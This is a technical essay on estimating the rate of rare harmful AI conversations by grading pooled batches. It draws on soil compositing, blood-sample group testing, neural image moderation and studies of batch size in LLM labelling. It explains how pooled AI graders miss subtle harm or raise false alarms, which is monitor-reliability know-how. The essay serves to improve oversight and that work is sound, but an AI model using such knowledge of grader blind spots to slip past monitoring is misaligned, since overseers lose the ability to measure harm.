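For text, equal portions have to mean that every conversation counts equally in the average, whatever its length. Cutting every conversation to the same length would not solve the problem of unequal lengths. Any spoonful of a well-blended fish represents the whole fish, but the first 500 tokens of a conversation may be harmless and the last reply dangerous. A grader that reads a long pool and gives an overall impression may not weight conversations equally, even if instructed to.

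### How well composites reproduce in soil

Contaminants in soil are often concentrated in small fragments. In *Sampling strategies near a low-order detonation and a target*, Jenkins, Hewitt and colleagues sampled the ground around a partly exploded mortar round in Louisiana. Concentrations of explosives in single samples ranged over five orders of magnitude. Composites of 25 randomly placed increments differed by a factor of about 60, and composites of 25 systematically placed increments by a factor of about three. However, the researchers had only four systematic composites, which they calculated from existing single-sample results instead of mixing soil.

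Clausen and colleagues made seven physical composites for each number of increments and took 30 grab samples from the same bank. For lead, the relative standard deviation (the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean) was 285% among the grabs, 14% among composites of 30 increments, 11% among those of 50 and 3% among those of 100. The researchers estimated by extrapolation that matching the precision of a single 30-increment composite would take about 100 grabs.

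Averaging alone can't explain so large an improvement. If the increments had varied as much as the grabs, composites of 30 should have had a relative standard deviation of about 285% divided by the square root of 30, or 52%. Grinding probably accounts for much of the difference, because the laboratory ground the composites before subsampling them but tested each grab by taking 1 or 2 grams from the top of an unground jar.

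The grabs averaged 5,060 milligrams of lead per kilogram, about twice the composites' 2,589. One grab, which probably contained a piece of a bullet, had a concentration of 79,020. The other 29 averaged about 2,510. Clausen and colleagues warn that small sets of grabs are likely to underestimate the mean. The mean of random grabs is unbiased, but most small sets miss the bullet fragments and come out low, while a few include one and come out much too high. When harm is rare, most small samples of conversations likewise underestimate its rate, and a few greatly overestimate it.

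The choice of method could also have changed whether the site was cleaned up. The screening level on industrial land for antimony, another metal in bullets, is 47 milligrams per kilogram. Upper confidence limits for the mean were 92 to 387 from the grabs and 19 to 29 from the composites, so only the grab results would have led to a cleanup. SERDP-ESTCP, a US defense research program, found a similar difference in precision for explosives. The range of upper limits based on 30 single samples was often twice as wide as the range based on five composites.

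Composites can also disagree. *A Critical Review of Discrete Soil Sample Data Reliability* (Brewer, Peard and Heskett, 2016) describes three composites of 54 or 60 increments from each of three contaminated sites in Hawaii. The results for arsenic, which had probably arrived in wastewater and spread evenly, were 220, 250 and 230 milligrams per kilogram. The results for lead from incinerator ash were 240, 270 and 350, and those for PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, were 19, 24 and 270.

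The laboratory tested the PCB composites again and got the same results, so the problem lay in the sampling. The researchers think that oil containing PCBs had formed tiny, highly contaminated lumps, and that 60 increments were too few to include them reliably. Someone who had collected only the two composites with 19 and 24 would have thought the method worked well. Rare harmful conversations are scattered similarly through a log. At a prevalence of 0.1%, about 90% of pools of 100 conversations contain no harmful ones.

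### Averaging a rare harm

Suppose an analyst draws 10,000 conversations from a log with a prevalence of 0.1% and divides them into 100 pools of 100. A grader reads each pool and estimates the share of its conversations that are harmful. The estimates are right on average but typically off by 0.01, or one conversation in 100. The variance between conversations is *p*(1 − *p*), or about 0.001, so the formula gives

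variance = 0.001/10,000 + 0.01²/100 = 0.0000011

The standard error is the square root of this, about 0.001, which is as large as the prevalence. Grading the same conversations individually without mistakes would give a standard error of 0.0003. Reading errors of one conversation in 100 account for about 90% of the variance in the pooled estimate. The analyst would need 1,100 pools, or 110,000 conversations, to match the precision of grading 10,000 individually.

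An offset would be worse. If the grader's readings were too high by 0.001 on average, equivalent to one extra harmful conversation in every ten pools, the estimated prevalence would double to 0.2%, and adding more pools would not correct it. An upward offset is also hard to avoid. Most pools contain no harmful conversations, and because the grader can't report a share below zero, any mistake on those pools raises the estimate.

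Laboratories check for offsets by testing blanks, which are samples known to be clean. An analyst could similarly have the grader read pools of conversations that people had judged harmless, and then subtract the average reading. But if each reading had an error of 0.01, 100 such pools would measure the offset with a standard error of 0.001, which would increase the standard error of the corrected prevalence to about 0.0015.

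Averaging works much better for common behavior. Roughly 20% of conversations in the donated health histories were high-risk. For a feature present in 20% of conversations, the same 100 readings would estimate its frequency with a standard error of 0.0041, compared with 0.0040 from grading all 10,000 conversations individually without error.

The cost of reading also limits the best pool size. PNNL's software uses a standard formula for the number of increments per measurement:

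best number = (*s*/*t*) × √(cost of a measurement/cost of adding an increment)

If the soil's variation is three times the laboratory's error and a measurement costs 100 times as much as collecting an increment, the best composite contains 30 increments. For conversations, the cost of adding an increment is almost entirely the cost of having the grader read it, because drawing another conversation from a log costs almost nothing. Suppose a conversation is 1,000 tokens long and each request has a fixed cost equivalent to 2,000 tokens for the instructions and the answer. At a prevalence of 0.1%, *s* is 0.032. If *t* stayed at 0.01 for every pool size, the best pool would contain four or five conversations.

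Scoring every conversation separately and then averaging the scores in groups saves no grading. Researchers sometimes calculate composites this way to evaluate a sampling design, as in a study of PCBs along a gas pipeline that EPA describes. The method assumes that mixing and measuring a real composite would add no error, so EPA describes the savings as potential.

### Comparing a composite with a limit

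To check whether any unit in a composite of *k* units exceeds a limit *c*, the analyst compares the composite's measurement with *c*/*k* instead of *c*. The one-fifth threshold for mixtures of five drinking-water samples is an example of this rule. If the measurement is accurate and the portions are equal, a result below *c*/*k* means that every unit is below the limit. A result of *c*/*k* or more means only that a unit might not be, since *k* units that each contain *c*/*k* would give the same reading as one unit at *c* and the rest at zero.

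The test must be able to detect a concentration of *c*/*k*, so if its detection limit is *d*, *k* must be less than *c*/*d*. The drinking-water rules in the eCFR allow at most five samples per composite, so they require a detection limit below one-fifth of the legal limit. For antimony, the legal limit is 0.006 milligrams per liter. One approved furnace method detects 0.003, so *k* would have to be less than 2, which rules out compositing. A mass spectrometry method detects 0.0004, so the formula would allow 14 samples, more than the rules permit. EPA suggests keeping pools smaller than the formula allows, to reduce the effect of measurement error.

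For conversations scored 0 or 1, *c* is 1, and one harmful conversation raises the pool's average by 1/*k*. If the grader's typical error is 0.01 and the analyst counts a reading as detectable only when it is at least three times that error, *d* is 0.03 and a pool can hold at most 33 conversations. In a pool of 100, one harmful conversation would raise the average by 0.01, which is equal to the grader's typical error.

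## Yes-or-no pools and the effect of dilution

A grader can report whether a pool contains any harmful conversation, as in Dorfman's blood tests, instead of estimating what share of the pool is harmful. Estimating prevalence from these yes-or-no verdicts is very efficient if the grader is perfect. If the grader makes mistakes, the result depends on how often it flags harmless pools and how often it misses one harmful conversation among many harmless ones.

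### From positive pools to a prevalence

Suppose that each conversation has a probability *p* of being harmful, independently of the others. A pool of *k* conversations contains no harmful ones with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and it is positive otherwise:

P(positive) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *Y* of *m* pools are positive, *Y*/*m* is an estimate of this probability. Substituting it and solving for *p* gives

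estimated *p* = 1 − (1 − *Y*/*m*)^(1/*k*)

*Sequential estimation in the group testing problem* (Haber, Malinovsky and Albert, 2016) attributes this formula to Gibbs and Gower, who published it in 1960. Like Watson, early users studied how often insects infect plants and put several insects on each plant because they had few plants to test.

If 10 of 100 pools are positive and each pool contains 100 conversations, the estimated prevalence is 0.105%. Dividing 10 by 10,000 gives 0.100%, which is slightly too low because some positive pools contain more than one harmful conversation. *Prevalence of tick borne encephalitis virus in tick nymphs* describes this simpler calculation as too imprecise unless the prevalence is extremely low, for example below 0.1%. The error also grows with pool size: at a prevalence of 0.1%, the simpler calculation is about 5% too low on average with pools of 100,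 but 50% too low with pools of 1,600.

For a perfect test, the variance of the estimate is approximately

variance = (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*)/(*mk*²(1 − *p*)^(*k* − 2))

With *p* = 0.1%, *k* = 100 and *m* = 100, about 9.5 pools should be positive, and the standard error is 0.00032, or 32% of the prevalence. Grading all 10,000 conversations separately would give nearly the same standard error (the variances differ by about 5%), while grading only 100 conversations separately would give 0.0032. The 100 pool verdicts estimate the prevalence almost as precisely as 10,000 separate verdicts because about 95% of the positive pools contain exactly one harmful conversation, and for those a "yes" gives the same information as a count.

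If none of the 100 pools is positive, the rule of three applies to the 10,000 conversations in them and gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the prevalence, the same as if the grader had judged each conversation separately. Both bounds assume that the grader misses nothing.

### A small upward bias

The estimate is slightly too high on average because the formula is curved. Each additional positive pool raises the estimate by a little more than the one before. Fifteen positive pools out of 100 would give 0.162%, and five would give 0.051%. The average of those two estimates is 0.107%, which is higher than the 0.105% from ten positive pools. Chance variation in *Y* therefore raises the estimate more than it lowers it. The bias is approximately

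bias = (*k* − 1)/(2*mk*²) × P(positive)/(1 − *p*)^(*k* − 1)

In the example this is 0.000005, or about 0.5% of the prevalence. That is negligible next to a standard error of 32%.

Haber and colleagues point out that no formula can completely remove the bias if the number of pools is fixed in advance. The average of any estimate based on *Y* is a polynomial in P(positive), whereas *p* depends on a *k*th root of 1 − P(positive), and no polynomial equals that root everywhere. Haber and colleagues also prove that an unbiased estimate exists if the analyst keeps testing until a set number of pools are negative. At a prevalence of 0.1%, an analyst using pools of 100 who stopped at the ninetieth negative pool would test about 99 pools on average.

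In 1987, Burrows published a correction that is easier to use. It replaces *m* in the formula with *m* + (*k* − 1)/(2*k*), which adds about half a pool. With ten positive pools out of 100, it lowers the estimate from 0.1053% to 0.1048%. The correction matters more in small studies. Haber and colleagues report that with ten pools and a prevalence of 10%, it reduces the mean squared error, which combines bias and chance variation, to a fifth. They also cite a survey of disease in wild fish that used only 12 pools.

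### The best pool size

If the number of tests is the only cost, the best pool is surprisingly large. Let λ = *kp*, the average number of harmful conversations per pool. When *p* is small, the variance is close to

variance = (*p*²/*m*) × (e^λ − 1)/λ²

This is smallest when λ is about 1.59, so the best pool size is about 1.59/*p*. Brault, Mallein and Rupprecht (2021), in *Group testing as a strategy for COVID-19 epidemiological monitoring and community surveillance*, note that about 80% of pools are then positive. Dorfman's scheme for identifying infected individuals needs most pools to be negative, so the right pool size depends on whether the goal is to estimate *p* or to identify individual positives.

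At a prevalence of 0.1%, the best pool size is about 1,590 conversations. Using 100 pools of that size would reduce the relative error from 32% to 12%, but would require 159,000 conversations. Grading each of those conversations separately and without error would reduce it to 8%.

Brault and colleagues calculated the same trade-off for a disease with a prevalence of 3%, aiming for a margin of 0.2 percentage points. Testing people individually would need 29,100 tests. Pools of 50 would need 1,349 tests but 67,450 people, and pools of 20 would need 1,973 tests and 39,460 people. The smaller pools would therefore need 46% more tests but 41% fewer people.

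The cost of adding each item to a pool matters for AI graders because they have to read every conversation. *Single and multi-objective optimal designs for group testing experiments* (Yeh, Wong and Zhou, 2025) includes a cost per person in designs for chlamydia screening at a prevalence of 7%. The designs that estimated prevalence most precisely spent more than half of the budget on one pool size, which was 17 when adding a person cost nothing and 10 when it cost a quarter as much as running a test.

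In the earlier example, conversations are 1,000 tokens long and each request has a fixed cost equivalent to 2,000 tokens. With a perfect grader and a prevalence of 0.1%, the best pool would contain about 60 conversations and would reach a given precision at about 65% lower cost than separate grading. The saving comes from sharing the fixed cost, so it cannot exceed two-thirds at these prices.

The pool size doesn't need to be exact. Halving it from the best value of 1,590 to about 800 raises the relative error only from 12% to 14%. Making pools too large is riskier. *Estimating viral prevalence with data fusion for adaptive two‐phase pooled sampling* gives the example of pools of ten when at least half the population is infected. At least 99.9% of pools would be positive, so it would be impossible to tell a prevalence of 50% from one of 90% using the results.

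The same could happen to an analyst who used pools of 1,590 because they expected a prevalence of 0.1%, when the true figure was 0.5%. All 100 pools would probably be positive, and the formula would give an estimate of 100%. Brault and colleagues suggest starting with a rough guess and adjusting the pool size as results come in.

### Why pools need random members

The formula assumes that harmful conversations fall into pools independently. If an analyst fills the pools in log order, conversations from one user, or from an hour when the system was faulty, may end up in the same pool. Suppose ten of 10,000 conversations are harmful, all from the same user, and all land in one pool of 100. Only one pool is then positive, and the estimated prevalence is 0.01%, a tenth of the correct figure. Shuffling the conversations first would spread the harmful ones over 9.6 pools on average and give an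 estimate close to 0.1%.

Shuffling doesn't undo clustering in the sample itself, such as when all 10,000 conversations come from one day.

Grouping similar units can help detect an outbreak. Brault and colleagues cite clinical evidence that pooling members of a household makes an infection easier to detect, because several infected people raise the amount of virus in the pool. But the simple formula would then underestimate how many people are infected.

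### Whether pooling cures false alarms

When the test is imperfect, Yeh and colleagues use a more general formula for the chance that a pool tests positive:

flag rate = Se − (Se + Sp − 1)(1 − *p*)^*k*

In this formula, Se is the chance that the grader flags a pool containing at least one harmful conversation, and Sp is the chance that it clears a pool containing none. Both are the same for every pool size.

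On this assumption, pooling almost eliminates false alarms. The earlier grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%. If the prevalence is 0.1% and the grader judges 100 pools of 100 conversations each, it should flag about 8.6 of the 9.5 positive pools and 0.45 of the 90.5 negative ones. About 95% of its flags would be correct, compared with 15% when it judges the 10,000 conversations separately.

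The corrected estimate also improves, with a relative error of 35% compared with 86% for separate grading. If the analyst wrongly takes the specificity to be 99.6%, the estimate changes from 0.100% to 0.101%, whereas the same mistake doubled the estimate from separate grading.

The improvement comes from running the grader 100 times instead of 10,000, which gives it fewer chances to raise a false alarm. Expecting fewer false alarms is reasonable if testing itself causes them, as when a dirty instrument spoils one reading in 200, but less so if the conversations cause them. For example, a novelist's harmless question about poisons might trigger the grader whether it reads the question alone or with 99 other conversations.

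*Improved Confidence Intervals of a Small Probability from Pooled Testing with Misclassification* models this second case. A pool's result is the highest result any of its members would have had individually, so one false positive makes the whole pool positive. If each harmless conversation has an independent 0.5% chance of triggering the grader, the chance that a pool of 100 harmless conversations tests negative is 0.995^100, or about 61%.

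| | Separate grading | Pools, false alarms per pool | Pools, false alarms per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Flags | 59 | 9 | 45 |
| Share of flags that are true | 15% | 95% | about 20% |
| Relative error after correction | 86% | 35% | 100% |
| Estimate if specificity is wrongly taken as 99.6% | 0.21% | 0.101% | 0.21% |

In the last column, pooling no longer helps. The pooled estimate is slightly less precise than the one from separate grading and just as sensitive to a small mistake about specificity.

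An analyst could find out which case applies with fairly little effort by giving the grader ten pools of 100 conversations that people have already judged harmless. If false alarms arise per pool, the grader has a 95% chance of clearing all ten. If they arise per conversation, it will flag about four pools and has less than a 1% chance of clearing all ten. No one appears to have published results from this check on logged conversations.

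An intermediate case is also possible. *Bayesian group testing regression with a shape-free dilution curve* (Yang and Hong, 2026) treats the false-positive rate for pools as a separate unknown, because contamination can accumulate when a laboratory combines many samples. In one of its simulations, the false-positive rate was 3% for pools but 1% for single samples. Assuming 1% for pools too biased the prevalence estimates. Estimating the pooled rate from the data either removed that bias or nearly halved it.

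### Dilution in blood and saliva

Combining one positive blood sample with many negative ones lowers the concentration of virus in the pool. *Hepatitis E virus infections in German blood donors* describes a test that reliably detects 4.66 international units of virus per milliliter. For the test to reliably detect a single infected donation in a pool of 96, the donation must contain 96 times as much, or about 447 units per milliliter. The limit also depends on the test's sensitivity. *Fulminant Transfusion-Associated Hepatitis E Virus Infection Despite Screening, England, 2016–2020* gives almost the same limit, 446 units per milliliter, for pools of only 24, because the test in England was a quarter as sensitive.

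Dilution therefore has little effect on strong positives and a large effect on weak ones. The usual laboratory test for SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, roughly doubles the viral genetic material in each cycle and records the cycle at which it becomes detectable. Brault and colleagues explain that a pool of 64 delays detection by six cycles, because 2⁶ is 64. A sample that is detectable at cycle 22 when tested alone becomes detectable at cycle 28 in the pool, which is still early enough. One that needs 33 cycles alone would need 39 in the pool, which is probably too late.

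In *Assessing the dilution effect of specimen pooling* (2021), Bateman, Mueller and colleagues chose 100 specimens to match the range of viral loads in their laboratory's first 838 positive specimens, and diluted them as pools of 5, 10 and 50 would. They estimated that sensitivity would be 93% in pools of 5, 91% in pools of 10 and 81% in pools of 50. Pools of 5 and 10 missed some specimens that needed 32 or more PCR cycles to detect, while pools of 50 began to miss specimens that needed 28.

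*Population wide testing pooling strategy for SARS-CoV-2 detection using saliva* reports that a laboratory detected 31 of 32 pools of 10 samples and 28 of 32 pools of 20, where each pool contained one known positive. The three-pool difference could be due to chance. The positive samples were also fairly strong, needing 25.6 amplification cycles on average, so the test might have missed more pools with a typical mix of patients.

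The largest loss of detections was in screening for hepatitis E. In *Hepatitis E virus blood donor NAT screening* (2019), Vollmer, Diekmann and colleagues tested 10,141 German blood donations both individually and in pools of 96. Individual tests found 17 infected donations. Seven pools tested positive, and retesting the donations in them identified only 8. The laboratory ran 122 pools, although 106 would have held all the donations.

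Dilution most likely explains why only individual testing detected some of the donations. Those donations contained less than 25 units per milliliter, far below the 447 needed for detection in a pool of 96. The laboratory used different commercial tests for pools and individual donations, but according to the later German study, the test used for pools could detect lower concentrations, so this difference should have favored the pools.

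| Virus | Pool size | Positives found |
|---|---|---|
| SARS-CoV-2, diluted specimens | 5 | 93% |
| SARS-CoV-2, diluted specimens | 10 | 91% |
| SARS-CoV-2, diluted specimens | 50 | 81% |
| SARS-CoV-2, saliva | 10 | 31 of 32 |
| SARS-CoV-2, saliva | 20 | 28 of 32 |
| Hepatitis E, donated blood | 96 | 8 of 17 |

Statisticians describe dilution with a curve that relates a pool's sensitivity to the share of its members that are positive. At a share of 100%, the sensitivity equals that of a single test, and it falls as the share decreases. One curve that Yang and Hong use in their simulations is

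sensitivity = Se × *x*/(*x* + *d*(1 − *x*))

where *x* is the share of positive members and *d* sets the strength of the dilution. With Se = 99% and *d* = 0.05, the test detects one positive in a pool of 10 about 68% of the time. The same curve gives only 17% for one positive in a pool of 100. Good results with small pools are therefore weak evidence about large ones.

A harmful conversation is just as harmful in a pool of 100 as it is alone, because conversations don't blend together the way blood samples do. A grader may still overlook it in the pool, but estimating how often this happens requires experiments on AI graders, because results from blood tests don't apply.

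### Lower sensitivity looks like lower prevalence

When harm is rare, a pool that contains any harmful conversations usually contains only one. If the grader misses half of those pools, the estimated prevalence falls by about half. Brault and colleagues show that the uncorrected estimate approaches the true prevalence multiplied by the sensitivity of the pooled test.

With a prevalence of 0.1%, pools of 100 and a sensitivity of 50%, the grader would flag 4.8% of pools instead of 9.5%, and the formula would give a prevalence of 0.049%. Testing more pools would narrow the interval but not correct the underestimate. With 10,000 pools, the 95% interval would run from about 0.044% to 0.053%, which excludes the true value. If no pools among 100 were positive, accounting for the 50% sensitivity would raise the upper bound from 0.03% to 0.06%.

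The hepatitis E results show this kind of error. Seven of the 122 pools tested positive, which, with an average of 83 donations per pool, would give an estimated prevalence of about 0.07%. The individual tests gave 0.17%.

Dilution does much less damage if the analyst knows how sensitive the pooled test is, because the analyst can then correct an estimate that would otherwise be wrong. Brault and colleagues calculated that at a prevalence of 3%, keeping the same precision after the correction would take 1,525 pools of 50 instead of 1,349, an increase of 13%.

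Many studies nevertheless assume that pooling leaves sensitivity unchanged. *COVID-19 prevalence estimation by random sampling in population* simulated pools of up to 200 people but fixed the sensitivity at 95% or 70% for every pool size. Maung and Zheng (2026), in *Evaluating treatment effects using group testing with retesting of positive groups*, also assume no dilution, which they call reasonable for small and moderate pools, citing Bateman and colleagues. But that study estimated a sensitivity of 91% for pools of 10, so ignoring dilution would make the prevalence estimate about 9% too low. That error may be acceptable in some surveys, but it would be much larger for pools of 100.

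### Why pooled results can't separate the two

An analyst cannot determine the loss of sensitivity from the pooled results alone. Suppose that a grader flags 8.6% of pools of 100 and raises no false alarms. The prevalence could be 0.1% with a sensitivity of 90%, or 0.2% with a sensitivity of 47%, since both combinations produce about the same flag rate.

Yang and Hong prove that retesting the members of each flagged pool doesn't generally solve this problem. Retesting seems like it should help, because higher prevalence should put more than one harmful conversation in more of the pools. Their argument has three steps, which are easiest to follow when every conversation has the same chance of being harmful.

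1. Let *s*ⱼ be the chance that the grader flags a pool containing *j* harmful conversations. The chance that a particular set of *j* members is harmful, the others are harmless and the grader flags the pool is *s*ⱼ*p*^*j*(1 − *p*)^(*k* − *j*).
2. The chance of every possible result, including the retests, depends on *p* and the sensitivities only through these products.
3. For any other prevalence *p*′, the analyst can replace each *s*ⱼ with *s*ⱼ*p*^*j*(1 − *p*)^(*k* − *j*)/(*p*′^*j*(1 − *p*′)^(*k* − *j*)). All the products stay the same, so the new prevalence and sensitivities explain the data exactly as well as the old ones.

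Some of these replacements are impossible, which limits the prevalences that fit. A sensitivity can't exceed 100%, and adding harmful conversations to a pool shouldn't make the grader less likely to flag it. The analyst may also know the false-alarm rate, *s*₀, and the sensitivity when every member is positive, *s*ₖ. A prevalence of 0.2% would exactly match a prevalence of 0.1% with a constant sensitivity of 90% only if the sensitivity were about 50% for pools with one harmful conversation and 25% for pools with two. That drop in sensitivity is implausible, so unlimited data could rule out the 0.2% prevalence.

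Real data would rarely be enough to tell the two cases apart. If the sensitivity were 47% for all positive pools, about 0.8 of every 100 pools would be flagged and contain more than one harmful conversation. In the lower-prevalence case, about 0.4 would. Distinguishing these two rates would take thousands of pools.

Comparisons between groups are more robust. Yang and Hong's model allows the chance of infection to depend on characteristics such as age, and their proof leaves the estimated effects of those characteristics unchanged, with only the baseline level uncertain. If this carries over to logs, pooled grading might show that medical conversations have higher odds of harm than coding conversations without giving a reliable rate for either. This would require the grader to lose sensitivity equally on both topics.

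The researchers tested how much dilution matters using hepatitis E antibody results from 6,790 participants in a US health survey, about 7.9% of whom were positive. The survey had tested everyone individually, so the researchers simulated pools of 5 and 10 from those results. Analyses that ignored dilution underestimated the baseline odds of infection by a factor of 1.2 to 2, depending on the type of dilution, but their estimates of the effects of age and sex stayed close to those from the individual data.

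Their own method removed most of the error, but it overestimated the baseline odds by about 13% to 15% when a pool's result depended on whether its antibody level exceeded a threshold. In separate simulations with mild dilution, the default version of their statistical test usually found strong evidence that there was no dilution, so such a finding is a poor reason to ignore dilution.

### Data that can separate them

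One option is to use several pool sizes. *Optimal group testing designs for estimating prevalence with uncertain testing errors* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2017) shows that the most efficient way to estimate prevalence, sensitivity and specificity together is to use three pool sizes equally often. For chlamydia, with a prevalence of 7% and a maximum pool size of 61, Yeh and colleagues obtained sizes of 1, 17 and 61. Most single samples are uninfected, so their results mainly reflect the false-positive rate. Nearly 99% of 61-sample pools include at least one infected sample, so their results mainly reflect the sensitivity. The middle size gives the most information about prevalence.

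This design assumes that sensitivity is the same at all three pool sizes, but dilution may make it differ. The design would also need very large pools for rare harms. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a pool would need about 4,400 conversations to have the same 99% chance of including a harmful one.

Yang and Hong relax the assumption by letting sensitivity depend on the share of positive members. Pools of 5 with one positive and pools of 10 with two have the same share, 20%, and therefore the same sensitivity. Comparing how often the two kinds appear among flagged pools cancels the sensitivity and leaves a quantity that depends only on prevalence. This works in theory, but at a prevalence of 0.1%, only about one in 22,000 pools of 10 would contain two harmful conversations.

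Larger pools would work better. About 1.6% of pools of 200 would contain exactly two harmful conversations, which make up 1% of the pool, as one does in a pool of 100. If the grader flagged half of these pools, the analyst would need about 12,000 pools of 200, or nearly 2.5 million conversations, to collect 100 examples and estimate the prevalence to within roughly 10%. The method would still fail if sensitivity depended on something other than the share of harmful conversations in the pool. In one of Yang and Hong's simulated tests, the chance of detection was about 73% for two positives in 10 but 60% for one in five, although the share was the same.

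Calibration pools, in which the analyst already knows the number of positives, are more practical. Yang and Hong expect them to be most useful at small shares, where ordinary data provide little information. For a log, the analyst could hide one known harmful conversation among 99 that people have judged harmless, and record how often the grader flags the pool. If the true sensitivity were 50%, 100 such pools would measure it with a standard error of 5 percentage points. This is a relative error of 10%, which is small compared with the 32% sampling error from 100 ordinary pools.

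The harmful conversation's position in the pool should vary, in case the grader reads some parts more carefully than others. As with any calibration set, the hidden conversations should be a random sample of the harmful ones in the log, including borderline cases.

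## How AI graders behave on pooled images and text

The formulas for pooled samples assume that a test responds predictably to a mixture. Some image-recognition networks nearly do so after special training. Language models that read many texts in one prompt behave differently, because the texts stay separate and the model's verdict on one can depend on the others.

### Merging images before the verdict

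Liang and Zou (2020) applied Dorfman's scheme to image moderation in *Neural Group Testing to Accelerate Deep Learning*. They assembled 48,800 test photographs, about 0.1% of which showed firearms, and trained a neural network to detect whether a pool of photographs contained any firearm. If it flagged a pool, an ordinary network checked each photograph in that pool separately.

The simplest way to pool photographs is to average their pixels. In an average of four, each photograph keeps a quarter of its original contrast and is overlaid with the other three. With this method, the system found 92% of the firearms in pools of two but only 64% in pools of four.

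Merging the photographs partway through the neural network worked much better. The network processes an image in layers. Early layers detect simple features, and later ones combine them into objects. Liang and Zou ran the first fifth of the layers on each photograph separately, kept the highest value of each feature across the pool, and ran the remaining layers once on the result. Taking the maximum preserves a feature that appears in only one photograph, whereas averaging would weaken it.

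The table shows the results with one round of pooled tests and one round of individual retests. The number of flagged pools can be calculated from the number of retests.

| Method | Pool size | Firearms found | Pools flagged | Computation compared with single tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged pixels | 2 | 92% | 1,497 of 24,400 | 56% |
| Averaged pixels | 4 | 64% | 1,666 of 12,200 | 39% |
| Merged features | 2 | 100% | 117 of 24,400 | 62% |
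| Merged features | 4 | 100% | 195 of 12,200 | 43% |
| Merged features | 8 | 100% | 282 of 6,100 | 36% |
| Merged features | 16 | 100% | 393 of 3,050 | 40% |

Merging features caused no visible dilution, but the test included only about 50 firearm photographs, so the true sensitivity could be as low as 94% even though the method found all of them. Liang and Zou also left out ambiguous categories such as holsters and military uniforms, which a real moderation system would have to handle.

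At most about 50 of the pools of 16 could contain a firearm, so at least 340 of the 393 flagged pools were false alarms, about 11% of the harmless pools. The ordinary network wrongly flagged 0.18% of single photographs. At that rate per photograph, only about 3% of harmless pools of 16 would have been flagged. The training may have contributed to the extra false alarms, because half of the training pools contained a firearm, compared with fewer than 2% of the test pools of 16.

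Applying the simple formula for yes-or-no pools to those 393 flags would give an estimated prevalence of 0.86%, almost nine times the true figure. Retesting removes most of this error. It also makes the final list more accurate than single tests would, because the system has to flag a photograph at least twice before counting it as a firearm.

Pools of 16 needed more computation than pools of eight because so many were flagged and every photograph in a flagged pool was retested. The design that needed the least computation avoided this by splitting a flagged pool into smaller pools before testing single photographs. It also merged photographs in stages, first in pairs and then in larger groups. It reduced computation by over 73%, still found every firearm and wrongly flagged only 0.02% of photographs, or about 10 instead of 88.

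Ghosh, Saxena and Rajwade (2023), in *Efficient Neural Network based Classification and Outlier Detection for Image Moderation*, trained a similar network to count the objectionable images in a pool. For a pool of eight, it gives a probability for each count from zero to eight. Each image belongs to several overlapping pools, and an algorithm finds the set of objectionable images that best fits all the counts. This overlap lets the method tolerate some wrong counts, whereas a scheme that clears every image in a negative pool can't recover an objectionable image the network missed there.

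Ghosh and colleagues found that counting outperformed yes-or-no verdicts when objectionable images were fairly common. A count adds information when a pool contains more than one such image, which is true of about a fifth of positive pools of eight at a prevalence of 6%, but only about one in 300 at 0.1%. To estimate only the prevalence, an analyst could add up the counts from non-overlapping pools without identifying which images are objectionable. However, a small tendency to overcount in harmless pools would bias the total, as with any averaged composite.

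### Why text does not blend

There is no obvious way to average the words of two conversations. A batched prompt contains each conversation in full, so adding more conversations doesn't dilute any of them, but the grader still has to read them all.

The order of conversations in a prompt can also affect a language model's verdicts, because the model writes them in sequence. When it judges the twelfth conversation in a batch of 25, it has already read the other 24 and written eleven verdicts, and any of this can affect the next one. Order makes no difference when portions of wastewater are mixed well in a jug, or when images are pooled by taking the highest value of each feature.

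Liang and Zou merged the internal features of several photographs and suggested text for future work. A developer could try this with several texts inside a language model, but it would require access to the model's internal layers and training on pooled examples, which customers of commercial AI models generally don't have. The experiments below all used ordinary prompts.

### Batches of posts and abstracts

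An early experiment found that batch size could greatly change the estimated amount of harmful text. Matter, Schirmer and colleagues (2024), in *Close to Human-Level Agreement*, used GPT-4 to look for violent language in posts from a forum for incels, men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. Two people labeled 3,028 posts, and GPT-4 labeled the same posts in batches of different sizes.

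| Batch size | Explicitly violent | Implicitly violent | Nonviolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28% | 14% | 58% |
| 20 | 26% | 12% | 62% |
| 50 | 21% | 9% | 70% |
| 100 | 22% | 6% | 72% |
| 200 | 16% | 2% | 82% |
| Average of the two people | 22% | 7% | 70% |

The share of posts that GPT-4 labeled violent fell from 42% to 18% as the batches grew. Labels of implicit violence, such as a sarcastic or coded threat, fell by 84%, and labels of explicit violence fell by 43%. Larger batches therefore reduced detection of subtle cases more than obvious ones, much as pooling many blood samples hides weak positives first.

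GPT-4's count of violent posts came closest to the two people's average when it labeled posts in batches of 50. In the smallest batches, of 10, it labeled more posts violent than they did on average. The researchers chose batches of 50 partly for this reason, and suggest treating batch size as a setting that adjusts the model's sensitivity. Adjusting it can make the total right for the labeled sample, but the same batch size may not work for another period or topic, where the mix of obvious and subtle cases could be different.

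Newer models have done better. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (Pipal, Vogel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 3,962 tweets about content moderation, in batches of 1 to 1,000. Six lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy when the batch size rose from 1 to 100. Claude Haiku 4.5 never lost more than 1.1 points. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, lost 27 to 36 points in the largest batches and often returned answers that the researchers couldn't process. Pipal and colleagues conclude that batches of 25 to 100 are safe for most current models.

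Their data differ from a log of AI conversations. Tweets are short, and 59% were positive in the simplest task, deciding whether a tweet was relevant to content moderation. Of the classes the researchers describe as a problem, the rarest was support for a particular law, which had 35 examples, or 4.5% of its sample, and results for it were unreliable. The researchers arranged the tweets in only one random order, so the experiment could not show how much individual verdicts depended on the order.

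Medical researchers use AI models to screen study abstracts, most of which are irrelevant. In *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* (Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues, 2026), four models screened 790 references on stem cell treatment after heart attacks, 93 of which were relevant. Gemini 2.5 Pro found at least 98% of the relevant references at every batch size, even with all 790 in one prompt. GPT-5 mini found 99% in batches of 100, 88% in batches of 200 and only 48% in batches of 400, though it still correctly rejected 92% of the irrelevant references in batches of 400.

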